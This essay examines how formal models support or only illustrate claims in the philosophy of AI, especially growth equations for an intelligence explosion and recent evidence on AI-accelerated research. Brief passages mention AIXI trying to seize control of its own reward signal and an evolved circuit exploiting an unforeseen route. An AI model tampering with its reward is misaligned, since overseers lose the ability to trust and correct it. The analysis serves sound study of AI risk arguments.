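# Formal models in the philosophy of AI: what they establish and what they only illustrate

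## What a formal model is and why philosophers of AI build them

A formal model is a set of explicit mathematical assumptions that represents a real situation, so that people can work out what follows from those assumptions. Economists and biologists have long used such models, and philosophers use them in logic, the theory of knowledge and the study of language. In the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI), they appear mostly in arguments about danger: whether AI systems would seek power, whether people could switch them off, and how fast a system could improve itself. Some of the arguments concern whether superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual domain, would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Most of these arguments were first made in prose, and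 the formal versions restate them as equations, games or theorems.

Recasting an argument as a formal model makes it easier to check, but also easier to overrate. Because a valid proof is certain, people tend to become more confident in the claim about real machines that its author wanted to support. How much more confident they should be varies a great deal from one model to another.

### Translation, derivation, interpretation

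An argument that uses a formal model has three stages. The modeller translates an informal claim into assumptions, derives what those assumptions entail, and interprets the result as a claim about the world.

Suppose someone wants to model the claim that competition will push AI developers to neglect safety. They could translate it into a game between two firms, each of which either tests its new system thoroughly or skips the tests. If both test, each earns 3. If both skip, each earns 1, because accidents hurt everybody. If only one skips, it reaches the market first and earns 4, while its rival earns 0. So if its rival tests, a firm earns 4 by skipping and 3 by testing. If its rival skips, it earns 1 by skipping and 0 by testing. It follows that a firm that maximizes its earnings skips the tests whatever its rival does, and both firms end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Game theorists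 call this structure the prisoner's dilemma.

Nobody can dispute the derivation. But to conclude that real developers will neglect safety, one must also assume that their real payoffs fall in this order, that they choose once, rather than repeatedly while observing each other, that no regulator or insurer changes those payoffs, and that firms act to maximize earnings. The model does not prove these assumptions, called bridge premises, but its result doesn't support the target claim without them. The target claim is the informal claim about the world that the modeller set out to support, test or clarify.

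Gibbard and Varian (1978), a philosopher and an economist, made the same distinction in *Economic Models*. They define a model as "a story with a specified structure". The structure is a set of bare mathematical postulates, and the story assigns meanings to the symbols, such as firms or prices. Explaining something with the model then involves two claims. The first is that the conclusions would hold if the assumptions did, which is proved mathematically. The second is that the assumptions are close enough to the truth to make the conclusions roughly true. This is a hypothesis that no argument inside the model can establish, so it needs evidence.

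Gibbard and Varian also give the hypothesis a more exact form. Let ε be the error the modeller will tolerate in the conclusions. The modeller's hypothesis is that, for some margin δ, the assumptions are accurate to within δ in the case at hand, and whenever they are that accurate, the conclusions are accurate to within ε. A theorem covers only the case where δ is zero, and a tiny error in the assumptions can make the conclusion badly wrong. If the two AI firms play exactly 100 rounds and both know it, reasoning backwards from the last round shows that they skip the tests every time. If instead there is always a 99% chance of another round, which also makes 100 rounds on average, both firms can rationally test in every round, provided each expects a single lapse to end the other's cooperation for good.

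### A theorem about voting and a game with coins

The gap between derivation and interpretation can be narrow. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about rules that turn a finite group of voters' rankings of three or more options into a single ranking for the group. He proved that no such rule can meet four conditions at once. The rule must work whatever rankings the voters submit. If every voter prefers one option to another, so must the group. The group's order of any two options must depend only on how the voters order those two. And there must be no dictator, a voter whose preferences always become the group's.

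Majority voting illustrates the problem. Suppose one voter ranks A above B above C, another ranks B above C above A, and a third ranks C above A above B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle and yield no ranking. A points system, with two points for a first place and one for a second, always yields a ranking, but voters can reverse the group's order of A and B just by moving C in their own rankings. Arrow's proof covers all other rules too, including any that have not yet been invented.

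This is about as close as a formal model gets to its target. A counting rule is already a mathematical object, a function from ballots to results, so the rules in the theorem hardly differ from the rules in use. The theorem's original target may have been just as abstract. In *Credible Worlds*, the economist Sugden (2000) mentions a reading on which Arrow was exposing an incoherence in the welfare economics of Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson, who had thought that an ordering of social states could be built from individual preferences. Even so, anyone who cites Arrow for the claim that fair voting is impossible needs the bridge premise that fairness requires all four conditions. The theorem also doesn't cover elections in which voters score candidates rather than just rank them.

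The gap is much wider for the checkerboard model in the economist Thomas Schelling's 1978 book *Micromotives and Macrobehaviour*. Schelling scatters dimes and pennies over an eight-by-eight grid, leaving some squares empty. A coin is content if, say, at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. He moves each discontented coin to the nearest empty square where it would be content, even if that makes others discontented, and continues until none are. The coins very strongly tend to end up in separate blocks of dimes and pennies, although any coin would be content in a mixed neighbourhood. Sugden confirmed this tendency by running the procedure on a computer.

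American cities have sharply segregated neighbourhoods, and Schelling's checkerboard model shows that mild preferences could produce such segregation. Public policy or strong prejudice could also have produced it, and one would have to study the cities to find out what actually did. Schelling wrote that such an exercise can at least persuade us that "certain mechanisms could work". A model used like this is an illustration, because it shows how something could happen without showing that it does.

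Yet the coin example is also a counterexample to the view that sharp segregation must come from deliberate policy or strong prejudice, because it describes a possible case in which segregation comes from neither. Whether a model proves a claim or only illustrates it therefore depends on the claim. A claim that something is possible, or that it is not inevitable, may need only one coherent example. A claim that no system of a certain kind can do something needs a theorem and some assurance that real systems are of that kind. Claims about what does happen or will happen need evidence from outside the mathematics.

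The derivation in Schelling's model is also weaker than in Arrow's. Sugden admits he cannot prove that segregation must emerge on the board, or even that it is very likely to. He has seen it happen repeatedly and thinks he has some sense of why.

### Getting from the model to the world

On Schelling's board, mild preferences cause segregation. Sugden sets out three ways of reasoning from there to real cities. One can argue that real cities have both, so the preferences probably cause the segregation there too; that they have the preferences, so we should expect segregation; or that they have segregation, so the preferences are probably at work. None of these arguments is deductively valid, since each relies on a general link between the preferences and segregation that the model shows in only one special case. Nearly all arguments about superintelligence are of the second, predictive kind.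 They are in a worse position than Schelling's because he had a real pattern of segregation to explain, while nobody has a record of AI catastrophes against which to check a mechanism.

Sugden argues that writing every assumption of a model into its conclusion turns the conclusion into a theorem with no empirical content. Schelling's conclusion, for example, would become that if people lived on a checkerboard, came in just two colours, and moved by his rule, then cities would be segregated. Schelling wants his readers to believe something far more general than what he can demonstrate with the checkerboard.

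Modellers usually respond by testing a result's robustness, the degree to which it survives changes in the model's assumptions. Sugden's other main example, George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market, can illustrate this. Sellers know the quality of their own cars, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Quality, measured in money, is spread evenly from zero to some maximum. A car of quality *q* is worth *q* to its owner and 1.5*q* to a buyer. At a price *p*, only owners who value their cars at *p* or less will sell, so the average car on sale is worth at most *p*/2 to its owner and 0.75*p* to a buyer, and nobody will pay *p* for it. The same holds at every price, so no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

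Sugden treats the 50 per cent mark-up as an incidental detail, like the age a novelist gives a character. He is probably right about the broad lesson that hidden quality discourages trade, but the total collapse of the market depends on the size of the mark-up. If the multiplier is above 2 instead of 1.5, a buyer who pays a suitable price *p* can expect to get more than *p* in value, and trade resumes. Because authors tend to announce the dramatic version of a result and defend the mild one, one has to ask which version is robust.

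Gibbard and Varian give robustness a special role in models that they call caricatures. Someone building an approximation distorts as little as they can while keeping the mathematics manageable, whereas someone building a caricature distorts on purpose, to isolate the effect of one factor that a more accurate model would obscure. Their example is a model of shopping in which a consumer either buys the information about which store is cheapest or picks a store at random. Although nobody shops like that, we can still learn something from the model if its conclusion is robust, meaning that quite different caricatures of the same behaviour lead to it too.

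But varying a model only produces more models. Sugden thinks the last step, from models to the world, depends on the models' credibility. People use what they know about Baltimore and Philadelphia to draw conclusions about Cleveland because they take all three to be the same kind of city, shaped by broadly similar forces. Sugden argues that we can treat Schelling's board as another such city if it describes one that could exist given what we know about how people behave, just as a realistic novel describes people who could exist. He later defended this view in *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms* against the ideas that models isolate the causal powers of single factors and that they only explore concepts.

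His account suits economics better than it suits the study of superintelligence. Readers can judge whether Schelling's coins behave like people because they know a lot of people. There is no real superintelligence to compare a model with, so judgements of credibility have to rely on analogies with humans, firms or present AI systems, and the dispute is often about which of these analogies is right.

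### Sharper concepts and better models

Some philosophers instead use models to find out what a word means or ought to mean. Rudolf Carnap, in a 1950 passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, called this explication, the task of "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, the new concept should resemble the old one, be exact, and be fruitful, and among equally good candidates one should take the simplest. The resemblance may be loose, as when zoologists improved on the everyday concept of a fish by leaving out whales.

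In the AI debate, "power" is an obvious candidate for formal definition. One could define a system's power as the number of future states it can still bring about, or as its chance of prevailing if humans try to stop it. A program that can print any of a million documents but cannot prevent anyone from unplugging it has a lot of power under the first definition and almost none under the second. Two people who agree that AI systems will "seek power" may therefore still disagree substantially, and defining the term reveals this. A definition can also mislead, because a theorem about power applies only to power as defined, while readers will still take the word in its ordinary sense.

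Timothy Williamson thinks philosophers should build many more models and worry less about counterexamples. In *Model-Building as a Philosophical Method*, Williamson (2018) argues that scientists who study messy things such as animals have mostly given up looking for laws without exceptions. They write down equations for foxes and rabbits that ignore the vegetation and allow fractional numbers of rabbits, such as 199.5, and they learn from these equations why the two populations rise and fall out of step. Philosophers, who mostly study humans, could do the same. His own example is a lottery with 100,000 tickets and one winner, which leaves out the complications of real lotteries because adding them would be a waste of time. Suppose you accept any statement that is at least 95% probable. Then you accept that the winning number is at least 5,001 and that it is at most 95,000, but you reject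 the combination of the two, which is only 90% probable.

Williamson writes that most models are "born refuted" because they contain assumptions that everyone knows to be false. Such an assumption is called an idealization when a modeller makes it to keep the model tractable. Pointing out an idealization is not yet an objection, because a model is displaced by a better model, one that keeps the old successes and handles more of the hard cases. This is a fair warning to critics of AI models, who often stop at the remark that no real system is like that. But it supports the modellers less than it may seem to, since the fox and rabbit equations became respected by matching real populations. Williamson also says that it takes skill to distinguish a model's informative features from artefacts of simplification. Skill cannot make up for some simplifications, such as leaving death out of a model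 that is meant to inform us about extinction.

Some theorists claim less for models. The game theorist Rubinstein (2026) has long regarded economic models as fables, never as descriptions of the world or tools for prediction. In *Economic Models as Analogies*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2013) hold that a model is often a "theoretical case", which economists compare with a real problem much as they would a past case. On either view, much formal work on AI would be respectable, but an author could not use it to assign a probability to doom.

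### Utility and expected utility

In much of this literature, modellers idealize an AI system as an agent with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number representing how strongly the agent prefers it. When the agent is unsure what an action will lead to, modellers compute the action's expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

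Suppose a delivery robot assigns a utility of 10 to delivering a parcel on time, 7 to delivering it an hour late, and 0 to losing it. The fast road gives an 80% chance of arriving on time and a 20% chance of losing the parcel, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The slow road certainly makes the parcel an hour late, so its expected utility is 7. A robot that maximizes expected utility takes the fast road. If the chance of loss rises to 40%, the fast road's expected utility drops to 6 and the robot takes the slow road. Doubling all the utilities, or adding 5 to each, would change none of the robot's choices, because only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities matter.

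The numbers summarize a pattern in the robot's choices and need not exist anywhere in its software. Theorems show that any agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if it had such a function. Those conditions are demanding: in the usual versions, the agent can compare every pair of options, and its preferences do not change over time or depend on how it arrived at a choice. People regularly violate these conditions, but Sugden observes that most economists still treat expected utility maximization as a well-grounded generalization about human behaviour and feel no need to justify it in each new paper. Philosophers of AI cannot simply rely on the same generalization, because the economists' evidence is about humans. The claim that a trained neural network will behave like a maximizer is a bridge premise, and researchers still disagree, as Richard Ngo and Alexander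 Turner do, about how much can be learned about trained systems from idealized agents.

### Why AI in particular

In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, gave the classic argument for taking a mathematical approach instead of waiting to run experiments. It had no smarter-than-human machines to study, and it held that trial and error would be too dangerous once such machines existed. As a warning, it cited a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell had a search algorithm design an oscillating circuit. One design lacked the capacitors a human engineer would have used. Instead, it used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified the signal from a nearby computer. If the researchers had tested their algorithm on a simulated board with only the features they thought relevant, they would never have noticed that this could happen.

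The story shows that testing can miss a failure, and just as clearly that a formal model can. A simulated board is a formal model, and this one lacked a feature that nobody had thought to include. MIRI concluded that designers need both extensive testing and a theoretical understanding of the search process. The complaint that there is nothing to observe has also weakened since 2015, because researchers now have very capable systems to experiment on. It still applies to the systems that will come after them.

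On AI safety forums, defenders of theorems argue that an assurance of safety should continue to hold as a system becomes more capable, in situations unlike any in its training, and for any further systems it builds. It should also justify very high confidence, because a failure might be irreversible. Test results do badly by this standard, while a theorem applies wherever its assumptions hold. The defenders concede that the assumptions have to describe real systems, that theory easily loses its connection to reality, and that theorems matter less if progress is gradual enough for developers to test, fail harmlessly and correct. Some critics reply that the sensible course is then to make sure developers get those repeated attempts.

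A sharper objection is that even a flawless, machine-checked proof that a training process yields a safe system can fail to apply to real training. If the proof assumes that training follows a smooth curve, but real training moves in small jumps, a jump at a fork can carry the system down the wrong branch. Defenders reply that this assumption was badly chosen, and that one should start with minimal assumptions, check them by experiment and build up from there. That seems like good advice, but it concedes some of the certainty that proof was supposed to offer, because a theorem that a system is safe whenever X is true supports confidence in the system's safety only up to one's confidence in X. If a proof rests on five independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be true, the probability that all five are true is about 77%.

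Practitioners of formal verification, who prove things about actual software, face the same problem. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes a chain from the properties people want, to a specification, to an implementation, to physical reality, with a substantial gap at every link. Proofs about a trained network may also require too much computation. The post *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* reports that, even for a toy problem, one serious attempt needed computation that grew almost with the cube of the network's width.

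In *Unbounded analysis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, defended a still more abstract kind of work, the study of programs that would need more computing power than any physical machine could have. His main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the last and moves in chess do not. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal continuation. No computer could run it, and Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 47 years later. But Shannon understood what kind of work a chess program has to do, which Poe had not. Yudkowsky reasons that someone who cannot solve a problem with infinite computing power cannot solve it with less.

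He also argues that precision helps debate, because defenders of a vague proposal can always answer a criticism with "Oh, I didn't mean that". AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, can't run on any real computer either, but Hutter specified it completely. When critics pointed out that it would try to seize control of its own reward signal, no one could give that answer.

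Yudkowsky acknowledges that errors may survive because nobody can run the code to expose them, and that the results may not carry over to realistic systems. A theorist may also simplify away the thing that was puzzling. Suppose the puzzle is how an agent could trust a successor that it designs to keep its goals. If the agent can simulate the successor exactly, the puzzle disappears, but only because the agent must then be bigger than its successor, and the interesting successors are not the weaker ones. Or the theorist may put the puzzle into one term of an equation and never say how to compute it. He suggests that in both cases a warning sign is that the paper was very easy to write. His remarks about what "current" algorithms cannot represent are now about a decade old, and some of what he thought could be studied only with pen and paper may now be open to experiment.

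Derivation is becoming easier. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues that AI agents have made such checking practical for complex arguments. His rule is "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." For formal models in the philosophy of AI, the human's part consists of four questions.

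1. What exactly does the author derive? It may be a theorem, a pattern in simulations or a single worked example, and it is often narrower than the sentence in the abstract.
2. From what? The list should include the definitions, since a word like "power" can carry an assumption unnoticed.
3. Which bridge premises does the target claim need, and what evidence is there for each?
4. Does the result survive changed assumptions, and if only a milder version survives, is that version still enough for the target claim?

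## Growth equations for an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still, until machines far exceed people in intelligence. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Many writers now call the process recursive self-improvement, a term that Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized (Salvaggio 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

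Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and each later gain is nine-tenths of the one before: 9%, then 8.1%, and so on. Every machine designs a better machine, as Good said, but none ever becomes more than about 2.7 times as intelligent as the first. An explosion requires the gains to hold up from one step to the next, and Good's argument includes no reason to think they will.

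### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing assumption in a 2010 paper, *The Singularity*. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for a system more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises.

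1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.

Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. He takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his claim is much weaker than a prediction of an explosion within days.

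For the first premise, he argues that the brain is a machine that we could eventually emulate, and that evolution, a process with no foresight, has already produced human intelligence. For the second, he argues that people will probably create AI by a method they can extend, as programmers can extend a learning algorithm by giving it more data or faster hardware. Ordinary human reproduction also creates intelligence, but we can't extend it in this way.

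Only the third premise needs a growth assumption. Chalmers proposes that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs one 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence passes a thousand times its starting level at the 73rd step. If every step takes a year, growth is exponential. If the first step takes a year but each machine works 10% faster than the last, the steps shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into eleven years.

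So the conclusion depends heavily on the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers supports only briefly. He suggests that even a small difference in design ability, such as that between Turing and an average human, can determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it can't show that returns stay proportionate over dozens of later steps. He adds that Chalmers treats intelligence as if it were design ability, though many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still could not have designed a computer.

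Both objections seem right. They leave the proportionality thesis without much support, though they do not show that it is false.

### Bostrom's formula

Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, split the problem in two:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. The formula is close to a definition, like the formula for speed as distance divided by time. It becomes a model only when someone adds claims about how the two quantities change as the system improves.

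Bostrom supposes that, once a system does most of its own design work, optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. He gets faster growth by supposing that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent needs half as much effort to gain the next unit of intelligence. In his worked example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level just before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18.

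These numbers follow if human designers supply a constant effort, which alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, and the system matches their effort at first and contributes more as it improves. Bostrom based the 18 months on Moore's law, the historical doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, together with advances in software. If roughly constant effort has produced steady doubling, he reasoned, recalcitrance must have been falling in inverse proportion to the system's power.

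Thorstad rejects both halves of that inference. Doubling the transistors on a chip does not double the computer's intelligence. From 1972 to 2022 the best chips went from 3,500 transistors to 114 billion, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The effort was not constant either, since keeping Moore's law going took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Bostrom mentions other routes to low recalcitrance, such as a single clever software insight or training on the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad grants that these might happen but sees no reason to expect them to sustain growth over many orders of magnitude.

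### One equation, three futures

A single equation can express most of these assumptions:

dI/dt = k × I^r

Here I is the level of intelligence, dI/dt is its rate of increase, and k sets the initial pace. The exponent r expresses how strongly each gain in intelligence speeds up further gains. In Bostrom's terms, if optimization power is proportional to I, constant recalcitrance gives r = 1, and recalcitrance that falls as 1/I gives r = 2. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of I, r is 0.5.

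Let I start at 1 and let k be 0.1 a year, so that intelligence initially rises by 10% a year whatever r is. When r is 1, the solution is I = e^(kt), ordinary exponential growth. For any other r it is

I = [1 + (1 − r)kt]^(1/(1 − r))

| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level after 5 years | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Level after 9 years | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Level after 9.9 years | 2.2 | 2.7 | 100 |
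| Level after 20 years | 4 | 7.4 | none: infinite at year 10 |
| Time to reach 1,000 | 612 years | 69 years | 9.99 years |

With r = 0.5, the bracket is 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 after 20 years, and squaring it gives 4. Intelligence keeps rising, but its yearly percentage gain shrinks from 10% to 5% over that period. With r = 2, I is one divided by the bracket, 1 − 0.1t, so I goes to infinity as t approaches 10 years. Any r above 1 produces this pattern, called hyperbolic growth, in which I reaches infinity in a finite time of 1/((r − 1)k) years.

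No physical quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must fail by the time its solution does. A defender of the intelligence explosion needs only the part of the curve before some limit slows growth. With r = 2, growth in the tenth year would still be extraordinary even if it stopped at a thousand times the starting level.

The equation therefore contains no argument for or against an explosion. Good, Chalmers, Bostrom and Thorstad could all accept the derivation and still disagree about r, which is an input. It is also hard to estimate r from a growth curve. With r at 0.9, 1 and 1.1, intelligence after 20 years is 6.2, 7.4 and 9.3, and noisy measurements could easily hide these differences. By year 100, intelligence has reached about 1,000 with r at 0.9 and about 22,000 with r at 1, and has become infinite with r at 1.1.

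### What is I?

The equation also assumes that intelligence can be measured on a scale where one system can be twice as intelligent as another, and nobody has such a scale. In chess, for example, a lead of 400 Elo points means expected odds of ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its Elo rating grows linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, rising tenfold each decade. Both descriptions are correct, but they imply different values of r.

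One of Thorstad's arguments cites a survey that found exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves. He infers that intelligence grows much more slowly than the underlying hardware. For chess and Go, at least, the linear trend is partly a product of the rating scale. But his opponents can't choose any scale they like either, because they need one on which a rise in intelligence brings a matching rise in the ability to design AI.

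Chalmers saw part of the difficulty and noted that his argument doesn't need the word "intelligence". It works for any capacity, provided that systems with more of it can create systems with more still, and that gains in it lead to gains in the other abilities we care about. The difficulty then lies in whether those two conditions hold. An AI system could get steadily better at making AI training efficient without getting better at diplomacy or medicine. The explosion would then be real but much narrower than the one Good described.

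### Thorstad's case against fast growth

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may reach the human level. He disputes the claim that self-improving systems will then grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they surpass people by orders of magnitude. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that several facts about growth count against it.

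The most important argument is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not help much, because the difficulty comes from the problems, not the researchers.

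Bottlenecks can also limit growth. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can be eliminated but the rest can't be reduced, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Improving hardware also requires mines, factories and power plants, and a delay in any of them can hold up the whole process. Finally, chips face physical limits, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom and denser chips are harder to keep cool. A new semiconductor plant also costs billions of dollars.

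These considerations lower r, but an explosion requires only that research productivity fall more slowly than research effort rises, not that productivity stay constant. Thorstad's own example of Moore's law shows how different these two conditions are.

From 1971 to 2014, transistor counts doubled roughly every two years, or about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore yielded about five doublings of the transistor count. If progress is proportional to effort, these figures imply an r of about 0.8, so growth would have slowed if the number of researchers had stayed fixed. If the chips had done the research themselves, so that effort rose in proportion to the transistor count, r would have been higher by 1, or about 1.8. The same diminishing returns that Thorstad describes would then be compatible with hyperbolic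 growth.

Thorstad can reply that more transistors do not mean proportionately more research, so his point about the slow growth of intelligence matters more to his case than it first appears. Doubling the transistor count would have to raise effective research effort by about 15% to bring r up to 1. If effort grew only with the logarithm of the transistor count, the increase from each doubling would eventually fall below that. The dispute therefore depends on how much research a more capable system can do, which general evidence that ideas become harder to find cannot establish.

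Thorstad's remarks about hardware are also less relevant to the version of the hypothesis that researchers now discuss most, in which AI systems improve AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed. He suggested that algorithms might already be close to the best achievable performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress since 2019 has cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from that year, by a factor of 700. This does not prove that another 700-fold reduction is possible, but it weakens the suggestion that little room for improvement was left.

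Still, Thorstad's main conclusion was about the burden of proof, and it was fair in 2024, because the philosophical arguments for an explosion had assumed a high r with very little evidence. He adds that without fast growth, anyone who predicts an existential catastrophe has more work to do to show that AI systems would become powerful enough to cause one.

### Measuring the returns to AI research

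In economics, an elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1%. In the growth equation, r is the elasticity of the rate of progress with respect to the level already reached. Cunningham and colleagues build their models out of such elasticities and arrive at the same three regimes. Growth fizzles when the total elasticity is below 1, is exponential when it is exactly 1, and accelerates without outside help when it is above 1. They also observe that Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" occur does not follow, because diminishing returns or a bottleneck can keep the total elasticity below 1.

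The growth equations track algorithmic efficiency because intelligence is hard to measure directly. Efficiency rises as developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. It affects further progress in two ways. Past discoveries can make new ones easier or, more often, harder to find, and better algorithms yield more capable AI, which does more of the research. The sum of these two effects is r, and growth accelerates if r is greater than 1. If the first effect contributes 0.6, the second has to contribute more than 0.4.

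With some rearrangement, the condition becomes a product of three numbers that has to exceed 1:

- the return to research, which is how many doublings of efficiency one doubling of research effort buys;
- the response of research effort to AI capabilities;
- the response of AI capabilities to algorithmic efficiency.

One can estimate the first of these by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For semiconductors, this ratio was about five. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues collect the published figures. Staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. Salaries made up roughly a third of the cost of developing models. Weighting staff and chips accordingly gives growth in research effort of about threefold a year.

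Efficiency is harder to estimate. One estimate for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, is also threefold a year, which puts the return to research almost exactly at 1. Another, for pretraining at the largest scales, is 2.5-fold, which puts the return at about 0.8. Two estimates for the whole training process, 3.5-fold and tenfold, put it at about 1.1 and 2.1. So the published estimates don't settle whether even the first of the three numbers is above or below 1, before anyone has estimated the other two.

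Some of the measured efficiency gains may also come from better data, which AI researchers can't easily multiply. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models using combinations of each year's public model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs 3.7 times. Their largest runs were tiny compared with those of leading companies, so the split may be different at that scale.

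Cunningham and colleagues then calibrate the whole condition. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They find that growth would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%, enough to double it every five points. They estimate the actual figure from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and put it at about 9% since coding agents arrived, or a doubling every eight points. This is below the threshold, but they think it has been rising and do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

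The estimate relies on reported speed-ups, and people are not very good at judging how much faster a tool makes them. It also depends on the return to research, which is uncertain. If that return were twice the assumed value, the threshold would be roughly half as high, and 9% would exceed it. The calculation is most useful for showing which measurements would change the answer.

### Whether chips hold back the researchers

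A million AI researchers would be of limited use if every idea needed a large experiment and the chips were already busy. In 2024, by one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 10% of its research compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments. If researchers and experiments are strict complements, like drivers and taxis, adding researchers alone does nothing once each experiment has someone to run it, but more and better AI labour continues to help if researchers can make up for scarce compute by choosing better experiments. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far researchers can substitute for compute, using changes in the relative price of the two, and their results were inconclusive.

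In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

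In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) of the research organization Forethought describes a feedback loop in which more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because the gain in labour was large relative to the gain in capability. He raised his estimate of the last link only a little, because factors other than AI probably also made progress easier in late 2025.

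Compute could be the constraint at the middle link, and Davidson barely changed his mind about that link. Progress roughly doubled in speed while training compute grew no faster than before. That is hard to reconcile with the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps unless compute growth also speeds up. But compute might still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and a doubling does not test that. Davidson concludes that an explosion has become more likely but that "it could still go either way".

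Davidson is not answering Thorstad, but his analysis is about the best reply to the bottleneck argument so far, because he asks at what point this bottleneck begins to bind rather than just observing that bottlenecks exist. His answer favours Thorstad more than the headline of a doubling suggests. If r stays above 1 only until research runs four times as fast, the result would be a growth spurt well short of the orders of magnitude in Thorstad's definition.

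Some algorithms save a lot of compute only in very large training runs. If the supply of chips were fixed, AI researchers would never reach the scale at which those savings appear, so past progress could overstate what software alone can do. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but argues that the size of the overstatement depends on how companies measure progress. If they compare algorithms every few months, as he guesses they do, the overstatement is small. He asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

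### What faster progress reveals about r

Ajeya Cotra of METR considered what would happen if the acceleration in the Anthropic findings compounded, and wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This assumes that r is above 1 and will stay there, which one episode of faster progress cannot establish. In the growth equation, progress can double in speed because r is high, so that each gain feeds the next, or because something has doubled k, which makes growth faster once but does not make it keep accelerating.

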